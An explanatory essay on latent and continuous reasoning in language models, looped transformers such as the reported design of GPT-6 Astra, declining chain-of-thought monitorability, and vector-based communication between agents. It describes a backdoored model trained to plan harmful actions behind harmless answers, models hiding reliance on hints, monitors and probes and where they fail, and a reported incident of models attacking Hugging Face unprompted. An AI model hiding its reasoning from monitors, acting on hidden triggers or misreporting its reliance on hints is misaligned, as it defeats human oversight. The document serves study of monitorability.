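### How one vector could hold several paths

Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut succeeded on logic because a single thought can represent several possible next steps. A small network of one-way streets shows how this could work. The streets run from S to A, S to B, A to C, B to D, D to E and F to C, and the question is whether someone starting at S can reach E or F.

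Each place has its own position in a list, in the order S, A, B, C, D, E, F, and a 1 marks every place reached so far.

| Step | Written search with an unlucky start | Continuous search | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to A | add A and B | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | go to C, a dead end | add C and D | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | return to S, go to B | add E | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | go to D | | |
| 5 | go to E | | |

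After three thoughts, the entry for E is 1 and the entry for F is 0, so the answer is E. The written search follows one street at a time and takes five steps.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can search this way in D thoughts, where D is the network's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected points. The best method known for written reasoning takes about n² steps, where n is the number of points. For a network of 100 points with a diameter of 10, that means 10 thoughts instead of roughly 10,000 tokens. But nobody has shown that written reasoning needs that many, so a shorter method may exist.

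The proof also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, as in the list above, so the vector needs at least as many numbers as there are tokens. This is easy for a puzzle with 40 symbols, but a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a few thousand numbers per hidden state would have to let the directions overlap, which could make the paths hard to tell apart.

Some experiments show signs of parallel search. Hao and colleagues made Coconut switch to words after one continuous thought. In one puzzle, the most probable next category, "lempus", had a probability of only 0.33. When the model switched after two continuous thoughts, "rorpus", on a different branch, had a probability of 0.87. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) used another training method on maths problems and found evidence of about three or four solution paths at each latent step.

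### Do trained models search this way?

A model can carry traces of several reasoning paths without needing them to get the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* by cutting Coconut's latent thoughts short. On both logic tests, Coconut almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts, whereas models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. They then trained models that could answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after latent thoughts. With the same training data for all three modes, Coconut's advantage over direct answers on the logic tests disappeared.

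*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reached the same conclusion with four pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion weights. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one point. The researchers also converted GPT-2's thoughts into words and found that the final answer was the leading candidate from the first thought onward. A version that reasoned in writing favoured the correct next link at first and the final answer only at the end. The Coconut model had apparently learned to find the answer while reading the question and copy it from thought to thought.

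By contrast, a two-layer model that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Its thoughts divided the probability among the correct next link and its neighbours. Across their small models, the number of values in each hidden state mattered more than the number of layers, which fits the proof's requirement for wide vectors.

Ordinary pretraining may explain the difference, because it rewards a model for settling on one next token. When the researchers gave the pretrained model Pythia-1B an equal mixture of several tokens as input, its last layers narrowed the mixture to very few candidates. A copy with random weights kept the mixture, and the narrowing grew steadily during pretraining. A related method, Soft Thinking, feeds back a weighted average of likely tokens instead of a hidden state. In QwQ-32B, this average produced almost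 the same hidden states as the single most likely token.

The search in the street example is therefore possible, and small models can learn it if they use continuous thoughts from the start. For language models converted to use continuous thoughts after pretraining, the best-known evidence comes from puzzles they can solve without thinking. Arithmetic would be a better test, because the thoughts do matter there. But *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments in which neither Coconut nor its best-known successor, CODI, improved when trained on several valid solutions to each problem.

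### Learning from a written solution

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, changed the training to close the gap in arithmetic. Instead of removing written steps in stages, they had one model practise two tasks side by side. As the "teacher", it reads the question, a written solution and the words "The answer is:". As the "student", it reads the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then reads the same words. Training minimises

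teacher's error + student's error + γ × average |teacher's h − student's h|,

where h is the hidden state at the colon just before the answer, the average covers all layers, and γ sets the weight of the comparison. Only the student's hidden states move towards the teacher's. By the time the teacher reaches the colon, its hidden state reflects the whole written solution, and the student has to arrive at a similar state without the text.

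On GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems, while written reasoning solved 44.1%. Without the comparison at the colon, CODI's accuracy fell to 24.5%. The researchers also had to leave the last step out of the teacher's solution, because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step and its hidden state would contain less of the reasoning.

On Llama 3.2 1B, a model about eight times as large, written reasoning scored 61.6% and CODI scored 55.6%. CODI also produces the same thoughts every time it is given the same question, so it can't improve accuracy as a model that writes can, by making several different attempts and taking the most common answer.

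### Newer methods

Coconut and CODI shorten the reasoning sequence but still produce thoughts one after another, so they keep the delay that makes written reasoning slow. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents LOTUS, which works on all the thoughts at once. LOTUS places a block of blank positions after the question for each expected step of the solution, then runs all the blocks through the model together several times. In training, each position's target is the token that would stand there in a written solution. When the model answers a question, it never converts these positions into words.

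On Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K. It reasoned 2.5 times as fast when the written solutions were equations, and 6.9 times as fast when they were sentences. Fan and colleagues report that no earlier latent method had matched written reasoning in models with more than a billion weights, and that the gap had grown with model size.

Another approach starts from random numbers and refines them into a set of thoughts in a few rounds. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), such a model kept 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning and answered 3.9 times as fast. In the same test, CODI kept 94% of the accuracy and answered twice as fast as written reasoning.

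LaTER, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), keeps the written chain of thought but puts a short stretch of continuous thoughts before it, so that the model can explore in vectors and then check the details in text. In the simplest version, which needs no training, a fixed matrix converts each hidden state into a form the model can take as input. At each step, the software also checks which token the hidden state would have produced, and it switches the model to text if that token is an end marker or if the model becomes very uncertain about the next token. The written part can still use the stored results of the latent part.

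Li and colleagues tested LaTER on Qwen3-14B. The table shows the results on the 2025 AIME competition, with each latent step counted as a token.

| Version | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0% | 15,730 |
| Latent steps, no training | 73.3% | 10,661 |
| Trained on shortened solutions, text only | 73.3% | 12,687 |
| Trained on shortened solutions, with latent steps | 80.0% | 10,575 |

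The text-only version is the fairest comparison because it learned from the same shortened solutions as the full system. Compared with that version, adding latent steps cut token use by 17% and raised the score by 6.7 points, or two more of the competition's 30 problems. The untrained version was less reliable on other models. It lowered OLMo3-32B's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 97.6% to 93.6%, and it made an 8-billion-weight model use 17% more tokens on one science test.

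LaTER also does very little of its reasoning in vectors. Its training examples averaged about 41 latent steps. If it uses a similar number on AIME, more than 99% of its 10,575 tokens are text.

### Tokens, seconds and model size

The next table compares the main systems with written reasoning on the same model. It shows GSM8K results for Coconut, CODI and LOTUS, and AIME results for LaTER. Each cell lists the latent method first.

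| System | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens or thoughts | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 124 million | 34.1% / 42.9% | 8.2 / 25.0 | 0.09 s / 0.26 s |
| CODI | 124 million | 43.7% / 44.1% | 8 / 25.1 | 0.062 s / 0.17 s |
| CODI | 1 billion | 55.6% / 61.6% | 8 / 25.4 | 0.27 s / 0.73 s |
| LOTUS | 3 billion | within 1 point | all thoughts in parallel | reasoning 2.5 times as fast |
| LaTER | 14 billion | 80.0% / 73.3% | 10,575 / 12,687 | not measured in seconds |

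Time savings were a little smaller than token savings. CODI used 3.2 times fewer tokens on the billion-weight model and was 2.7 times as fast. On ProntoQA, Coconut used about ten times fewer tokens but was less than eight times as fast. The models also spend time reading the question and writing the answer, which better compression of the reasoning can't reduce. The billion-weight model takes 0.16 seconds even when it doesn't reason.

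Hao's and Shen's teams measured these times on a single chip answering one question at a time. Companies serve many users at once, so the times are weak evidence about the cost per answer. That cost depends mainly on how many tokens each thought replaces. CODI's six thoughts and two markers replaced about 25 tokens when the written solutions were equations and 69 when they were sentences.

In the same experiments, the billion-weight model took 1.62 seconds and was right 54.1% of the time when it reasoned in sentences. When it reasoned in bare equations, it took 0.73 seconds and was right 61.6% of the time. CODI took only 0.27 seconds but lost most of that gain in accuracy. Switching from sentences to equations therefore gave about two-thirds of CODI's time saving while keeping the reasoning readable.

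Larger models have so far gained less from Coconut. Hao and colleagues found that it raised Llama 3.2 3B's GSM8K score from 26.0% without reasoning to 31.7%, but Llama 3 8B's only from 42.2% to 43.6%. They suggest that models with more language training find it harder to switch to another form of reasoning. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, Coconut scored 8.5 points below written reasoning on GPT-2 and 23.7 points below it on Llama 3.2 1B.

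The length of the reasoning is an equally serious limit. CODI was most accurate with six thoughts and got worse with more. Coconut's training became unstable with three thoughts per step instead of two. These methods replace written solutions of a few dozen tokens, while Qwen3-14B writes more than 15,000 tokens on an AIME problem. Li and colleagues kept some written reasoning in LaTER because earlier methods without it had lost accuracy on hard maths. LOTUS shows that the gap at 3 billion weights can be closed for school arithmetic, but no system described here has replaced a chain of thousands of tokens with vectors alone.

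### Can people read the thoughts?

Researchers can convert a continuous thought into token probabilities, as an ordinary model does at every step, to see which tokens the thought would have produced. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this with a problem about someone who solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Coconut correctly answered 70 minutes. The top tokens at three of its latent positions were 30, 40 and 70. The tokens 3 and 10 ranked near the top just before the 30, and 5 and 8 did just before the 40.

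To find out how common this is, the researchers searched the ten most likely tokens at each position for a complete correct solution. They found one in 65% to 93% of the cases where the answer was right, depending on the model and training method. This search could take some numbers from the question itself. When it couldn't, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for every system except Coconut on GPT-2, because the thoughts mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them. Solutions borrowed from unrelated problems turned up in at most 8% of cases, so chance alone does not explain the matches.

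That search works only if someone already knows the solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that proposes a calculation for each thought and then tests it by changing the question. If a thought contains 3 × 10 = 30, changing 3 crosswords to 4 should turn the 30 into a 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could reconstruct and confirm a solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. On Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower. Wrong answers, which are often the ones developers most want to understand, were also much harder to explain.

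Both systems learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts resemble those solutions. A model that developed latent reasoning during pretraining, with less guidance from human text, might be much harder to decode. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also caution that finding a solution in the thoughts doesn't prove that the model used it.

Researchers may be able to detect a particular kind of reasoning without translating the thoughts. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a Coconut-style GPT-2 on social dilemmas with two trigger symbols. The first made the model reason towards harmful actions but still give a harmless answer. When the second was added, the model gave the harmful answer. Ramjee then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, on examples with the second trigger present to tell whether the first was active. The probe also worked without the second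 trigger, when nearly all the answers were harmless. It was right 89.4% of the time at the first thought but only 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ramjee takes this as evidence that harmful plans form early and fade as the model settles on a harmless answer. A simpler possibility is that the probe picked up a trace of the first trigger symbol itself, since in both comparisons only one set of questions contained it. Such a trace could also fade from one thought to the next.

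In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written and latent reasoning directly. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's opinion about the answer, and trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B to rely on it to varying degrees. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint but not without it. Monitors then had to detect this reliance from a single response.

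On maths questions, the written reasoning helped show when a model had followed the hint, because its working then ended in a different number from its answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. A monitor that read the decoded thoughts of a latent model did about as well as one that read a written chain. Neither result held for common-sense questions, where a model could write a plausible case for whatever answer the hint suggested and the decoded thoughts were mostly uninformative.

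The most consistent monitor was a probe on the hidden states at the answer, which worked for written reasoning, latent reasoning and no reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. But their probe was less dependable on unfamiliar common-sense questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell to 0.74 for CODI and to 0.53 for SIM-CoT, a similar system with closer supervision of each thought. For written reasoning, its score fell much less, to 0.76.

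A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, while a person reading a chain of thought can notice behaviour nobody thought to look for. Ferreira and colleagues tested one small model and one kind of hint, which always gave the correct answer. They leave open whether the signal would survive further training that favoured hiding it.

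## Have leading models moved reasoning from text into extra internal computation?

A company can move some reasoning out of text by having a model do more calculation before each token. The model then needs to write down fewer intermediate results, and what it does write can still be ordinary English. In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra to do this by running some of its layers several times for each token. Without writing out intermediate steps, Astra can solve much harder problems than earlier models could. It is less clear how much the repeated layers contribute, because models also get better at unwritten reasoning by becoming better at predicting text.

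### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer with 20 layers sends each token's list of numbers through them once, from the first to the last. In a looped version, the numbers might pass through layers 1 to 5, then through layers 6 to 15 three times, and finally through layers 16 to 20. At the end of the first and second rounds, the output of layer 15 becomes the input of layer 6. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, call the number of layers a token passes through the effective depth:

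effective depth = fixed layers + rounds × looped layers.

In this example, that is 10 + 3 × 10 = 40 layers. The table compares the looped model with two ordinary ones, assuming 100 million weights per layer and two arithmetic operations per use of a weight. It leaves out the weights that handle the vocabulary.

| Model | Weights | Arithmetic per token | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 layers | 2 billion | 4 billion operations | 20 |
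| Looped, 20 layers | 2 billion | 8 billion operations | 40 |
| Ordinary, 40 layers | 4 billion | 8 billion operations | 40 |

The looped model does as much arithmetic per token as the 40-layer model but has only half as many weights to store and to learn with. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the commercial appeal as getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. In this example, the looped model would use less computing power than the ordinary 20-layer model only if it wrote fewer than half as many tokens.

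The looped model may well write less, because the loop removes one of the main reasons for writing. If layer 14 produces the 84 in the pencil sum and layer 10 does the addition, an ordinary model has to write the 84 down first. The looped model runs layer 10 again in the second round, so it can add to the 84 straight away and answer 113 without writing any intermediate step.

### Forty layers or twenty thousand

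The loop ends each time the model produces a token, and only a token can carry a final result back to the first layer. The looped model's longest hidden calculation is therefore 40 layers, even in a 1,000-token answer. An ordinary 20-layer model that produced 1,000 continuous thoughts instead of tokens would run a single hidden calculation of 20,000 layers. At five heavy operations per layer, the count used in the Aether essay, the looped model performs up to 200 operations between tokens, while the model with continuous thoughts would perform 100,000. Roger's definition allows at most 100,000 for a system that reasons in text.

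The gap shrinks if the model loops more times. With 200 rounds instead of three, each token would pass through 10 + 200 × 10 = 2,010 layers. That is 10,050 heavy operations, slightly over the stricter limit of 10,000 that the Aether essay proposes. Both versions would have 2 billion weights, so you can't tell from a model's size how much it can work out between words. A model that runs only a few rounds still depends on its written reasoning for long problems, but several hundred rounds might remove that dependence.

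### Two small looped models

Outsiders can study looping only in small models. Huginn (Geiping et al., 2025) has 3.5 billion weights and loops some of its middle layers. ByteDance's Ouro models (2025) have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and loop all their layers. The larger one has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. That is about twice the depth of Qwen3-235B, which has roughly 90 times as many weights.

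Ouro also lets researchers change the number of rounds after training, so they can test the effect of extra depth on the same model. Wang and colleagues ran both sizes with four, six and eight rounds. Accuracy stayed about the same from four to eight rounds on most tasks. With only two rounds, the models repeated themselves too often on hard tasks to be useful. Huginn, which was trained only to predict text, reasoned too poorly on school maths to be a good subject for the main experiments.

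To measure monitorability, the researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess that happened to be correct. A separate language model then read the chain of thought and flagged it if it acknowledged the hint and relied on it. Some successes would have occurred without the hint, so the researchers first estimated the smallest share that must be due to it:

share due to hint = (success rate with hint − success rate without) / success rate with hint

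monitorability = share of successes flagged / share due to hint, up to a maximum of 1.

If a model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, at least 0.6/0.8 = 75% of its successes depend on the hint. A monitor that flags 60% of the successes would then give a score of 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

The clearest declines came in stress tests, which the researchers designed to be harder on the monitor. These are the scores for the smaller Ouro model in one of them:

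| Task | Four rounds | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, extra rounds did not consistently change how much a monitor could learn from the chain of thought. The logic set, which had the largest drop, contained only 50 questions, and eight rounds is twice the number Ouro normally uses. Still, the drop does not seem to result from the model getting worse at the tasks, since changes in success rate and changes in monitorability were almost uncorrelated (−0.126). The length of the text did not fully explain the drop either.

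In some answers with more rounds, the model described the hint as a check on its own working or did not mention it. Calling the hint a check could be honest if the extra rounds had let the model solve the problem by itself. But the scores cover only questions on which the hint raised the success rate, so on average the hint helped the model reach the answer.

Wang and colleagues then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. The models also differed in training data and writing style, which could hide a real effect or create a false one. Together, the findings suggest that more rounds can make a given model's reasoning less informative on some tasks, but that a looped model can still be about as monitorable as an ordinary one. All the models studied were far smaller than Astra.

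### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development.

AI safety researchers reacted with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He told Kahn that written reasoning had been one of the few ways to reconstruct an incident two months earlier, in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative.

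OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within days that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper with Korbak and others that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. That paper also raised the possibility that looped designs would reduce a model's need to put its reasoning into words.

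A factor of two is small compared with what continuous thoughts would allow. OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, but suppose it had 100. If Pachocki's "depth" means layers in sequence, Astra would then pass each token through at most 200 layers. That would be about 1,000 heavy operations, a tenth of the Aether essay's limit. Astra would still have to write down intermediate results for any problem that takes a very long chain of steps. On this evidence, it is wrong to call Astra a "neuralese" model.

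The figure is less reassuring about the change from one model to the next, because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, rather than with GPT-5.6, Astra's immediate predecessor. If GPT-5.6 was shallower than GPT-4, depth may have more than doubled from GPT-5.6 to Astra. Even a doubling could matter a good deal for short calculations, such as sums that used to need one written intermediate result and now need none.

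Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. That amounts to an acknowledgement that OpenAI uses looping, but it is Kahn's paraphrase. Hashim observes only that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence and that OpenAI referred further questions to Pachocki's statement. In early December, some researchers still called Astra "reportedly" looped. Astra is therefore probably looped, but the evidence for the details of its design is an anonymous source and a limit on depth.

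Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI itself reported that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of previous models, which is the outcome OpenAI's critics had feared. That finding does not depend on whether the model loops.

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further until the reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, raised a concern that would remain even if OpenAI went no further. The arithmetic above gives some support to the worry that companies could extend the technique, because going from three rounds to 200 requires no new kind of architecture. But nobody has shown that a leading model would gain enough from hundreds of rounds to justify the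 computation, and Ouro gained little from going beyond four.

### Fewer mistakes, fewer words

Astra's reasoning could also have become less informative because Astra is a better model. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes along the way, so it writes less to recover from them, an explanation Wang and colleagues draw from earlier research. Suppose a problem takes ten sentences to solve and each mistake takes four more to notice and repair. A model that makes a mistake in one sentence out of five needs about 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 sentences. A model that makes a mistake in only one out of 20 needs about 12, a third fewer, without moving any reasoning into its layers.

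The discarded sentences may have been useful to a monitor, because a model's false starts and its reasons for abandoning them show something about how it makes decisions. This may be why OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought tended to be easier to monitor.

Astra is much more capable than its predecessor in some respects. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of logic puzzles that also tests generalisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its lead on an index of coding tasks was much smaller. Raschka refers to "architecture rumors" and leaves open whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. Because Astra differs from GPT-5.6 in capability and probably also in architecture, comparing the two cannot show which difference made the reasoning harder to monitor.

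Fewer mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also does very well without writing any working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models maths problems and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had got beyond about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix. These times estimate how difficult the problems are, not how long the model took or how many steps it carried out. Wang and colleagues cite two other investigations that found strong reasoning in Astra, one of them on complex problems without a chain of thought.

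These tests show that Astra can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than its predecessors could. They don't show how often it does so in normal use, where it may still write out its working. A monitor can't count on seeing a calculation just because earlier models needed to write it down.

### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

Before a language model learns to be an assistant, it learns to predict text, a stage that researchers call pretraining. They measure its success by perplexity, which is

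perplexity = e^(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

Suppose a document says "7 boxes of 12 and 29 loose pencils make 113". For the last three words, a weak model might give "pencils" a probability of 0.5, "make" 0.8 and "113" only 0.1, because it can't do the sum in one pass. Its perplexity on these words would be about 2.9. If it learned to do the sum in one pass and gave "113" a probability of 0.8, the perplexity would fall to about 1.5. The document doesn't show the working, so the model has to do the calculation internally to make the better prediction.

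Pretraining therefore rewards unwritten reasoning even if no one penalizes the model for using tokens or redesigns it to loop. It rewards the model for getting to 113, but not for writing out the steps. A later penalty on length may then encourage the model to use unwritten reasoning more often.

In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues used two indirect measures of monitorability: how capable a model is without a written chain of thought (no-CoT capability), and how far it can control the contents of its written reasoning. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder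 to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

In September, Pachocki had said that monitoring might become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The study supports this, since better perplexity alone improves capability without chain of thought. But it also lists architecture as a cause, so the people who worried about Astra's design had identified a real mechanism, even if OpenAI made only modest use of looping.

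Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's perplexity measurements for its models and proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluation organisation METR, analysed the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

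The change in pace may help explain why unwritten reasoning became a concern only recently. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length in writing. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. So models improved for several years largely by making better use of text, and they are now also getting better at what they can do before writing anything.

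Perplexity covers only pretraining, and scores from different model families aren't directly comparable if the models split text into tokens differently or learned from different data. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden bend in the graph is an artefact of the measurement. The blog describes this as possible but doubtful.

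The effects of perplexity and architecture are also hard to separate. A looped model does more computation before each prediction, so looping could lower perplexity and thereby raise no-CoT capability. A clean test would compare a looped model and an ordinary model with the same perplexity. If the looped model solved harder problems without writing out its reasoning, better prediction would not explain the difference.

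In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum writer draganover (2026) makes a rough version of this comparison. Draganover finds a strong correlation between a model's perplexity and its later no-CoT capability, and argues that architectural changes, including the one reported for Astra, can raise that capability further. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that OpenAI's trend line includes Astra, which makes Astra look normal for its perplexity. According to the summary, when draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another.

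If the summary's numbers are accurate, better prediction alone is unlikely to explain Astra's performance. Looping is the obvious possible explanation for the rest, but a change in training could have had the same effect. The data also has gaps because outsiders can't always turn off a model's reasoning through commercial services. For example, the analysis excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the problems.

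### The trend beyond one model

According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is also less monitorable than the company's earlier models. A decline at two companies is easier to explain by something they share, such as rising capability or better pretraining, than by one company's design. But Google may have changed its architecture too, and a model can become less monitorable without doing more of its reasoning inside the layers.

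AISI tests leading models before their release to track the properties that make monitoring possible. In May 2026, it predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode unless developers intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the institute, reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. No-CoT capability is only one of them, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also covers monitors that review a system's actions. The overall finding therefore covers more than hidden reasoning, and it does not identify looping as the cause.

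The institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires a long chain of reasoning.

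## Can language-model agents work together without words?

Language models that share a task usually exchange text. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *The Latent Space*, that this is wasteful because models have to convert their internal numbers into words and back. Engineers have built channels that skip the conversion. Separately, agents have developed their own jargon while using ordinary text. News reports often confuse the two.

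### What one agent can send another

An agent can send numbers from several points in its computation. The earliest are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. A sender can average the embeddings of several likely tokens and send the result, which is much like the receiver's ordinary input.

Hidden states come from later layers and can include results that no single token expresses. But a model has to learn to use them as input, as Coconut models learned to use their own hidden states.

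The key-value (KV) cache is much larger. For every token and every layer, it stores a "key", which attention uses to find relevant positions, and a "value", which holds the information to retrieve. An agent that sends its cache passes on everything it has stored about the text it has processed.

### Debating in averaged embeddings

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, used averaged embeddings in debates between models. Two models answered a question, received each other's answers and revised their own, for three rounds in all. In their method, CIPHER, each step of an answer was a vector:

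message vector = p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + … + p_V × e_V,

where p is the probability that the sender gives to a token, e is that token's embedding, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the sender gives "9" a probability of 0.55 and "6" a probability of 0.45, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The message is then (0.55, 0.45). In text, the sender would probably write "9", and the receiver would never learn that "6" was a close second. After the debate, software converts each vector into the token with the nearest embedding, so people can read an approximate version.

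With two copies of Llama 2 70B, CIPHER scored 85.0% on arithmetic and a debate in text scored 81.1%. On school maths, the scores were 66.0% and 64.8%. Each test had 200 questions, so the difference in school maths was only two or three questions, and the text debates' scores varied by about that much.

Most of the benefit of debating didn't depend on exchanging vectors. When Llama 2 70B debated the weaker LLaMA 65B on arithmetic, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 60.5% when they debated in text and from 35.0% to 62.5% when they used vectors.

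Pham and colleagues also tried using averages only where the sender was uncertain about the next token, which worked about as well as using them everywhere. Using them only where the sender was confident worked much worse. This makes sense because when one token has nearly all the probability, the average is almost identical to that token's embedding.

CIPHER was designed to improve accuracy by keeping information that sampling discards. It doesn't make messages shorter, since every vector still takes a full forward pass. Pham and colleagues openly gave up readability for accuracy, writing that "we do not necessarily need to understand the intermediate debates amongst LLMs".

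### From one cache to another

Sending a cache can save time, because the sender has already computed it and doesn't have to write anything. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a cache could contain useful information beyond the text it covers. They had a model read worked examples and then a question, and deleted the stored results for the examples before it answered. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it kept everything. The stored results for the question therefore already contained most of the benefit of the examples.

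Their system connects two different models in four steps:

1. The sender and the receiver both read the question and build their own caches.
2. Software matches the two caches. It pairs up tokens, because the models may split the same text differently, and it pairs up layers, starting from the last.
3. A separate network, the "fuser", uses each pair of entries to calculate a change to the receiver's entry. A learned switch for each layer decides whether to apply the change.
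4. The receiver writes its answer using the altered cache.

The researchers trained only the fuser, on 500,000 examples, and left both models unchanged. The table shows results on multiple-choice tests for a receiver with 0.6 billion weights (Qwen3) and a sender with 0.5 billion (Qwen2.5). In the text version, the sender wrote an analysis of the question for the receiver to read.

| Test | Receiver alone | With a text message | With a cache |
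|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 35.5% in 0.29 s | 41.0% in 1.52 s | 42.9% in 0.40 s |
| Science facts | 39.2% in 0.27 s | 44.0% in 0.81 s | 52.6% in 0.30 s |
| Harder science | 41.0% in 0.29 s | 49.5% in 1.00 s | 54.5% in 0.36 s |
| Knowledge in Chinese | 32.0% in 0.26 s | 35.9% in 1.51 s | 41.8% in 0.34 s |

Nearly all the time saved came from not writing the message. On the general knowledge questions, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write about 80 tokens, while fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds. The speedup therefore depends on how long the message would have been. The cache was only 1.5 times as fast as text with a sender that finished its messages quickly, but 14 times as fast with one that tended to ignore instructions and write at length.

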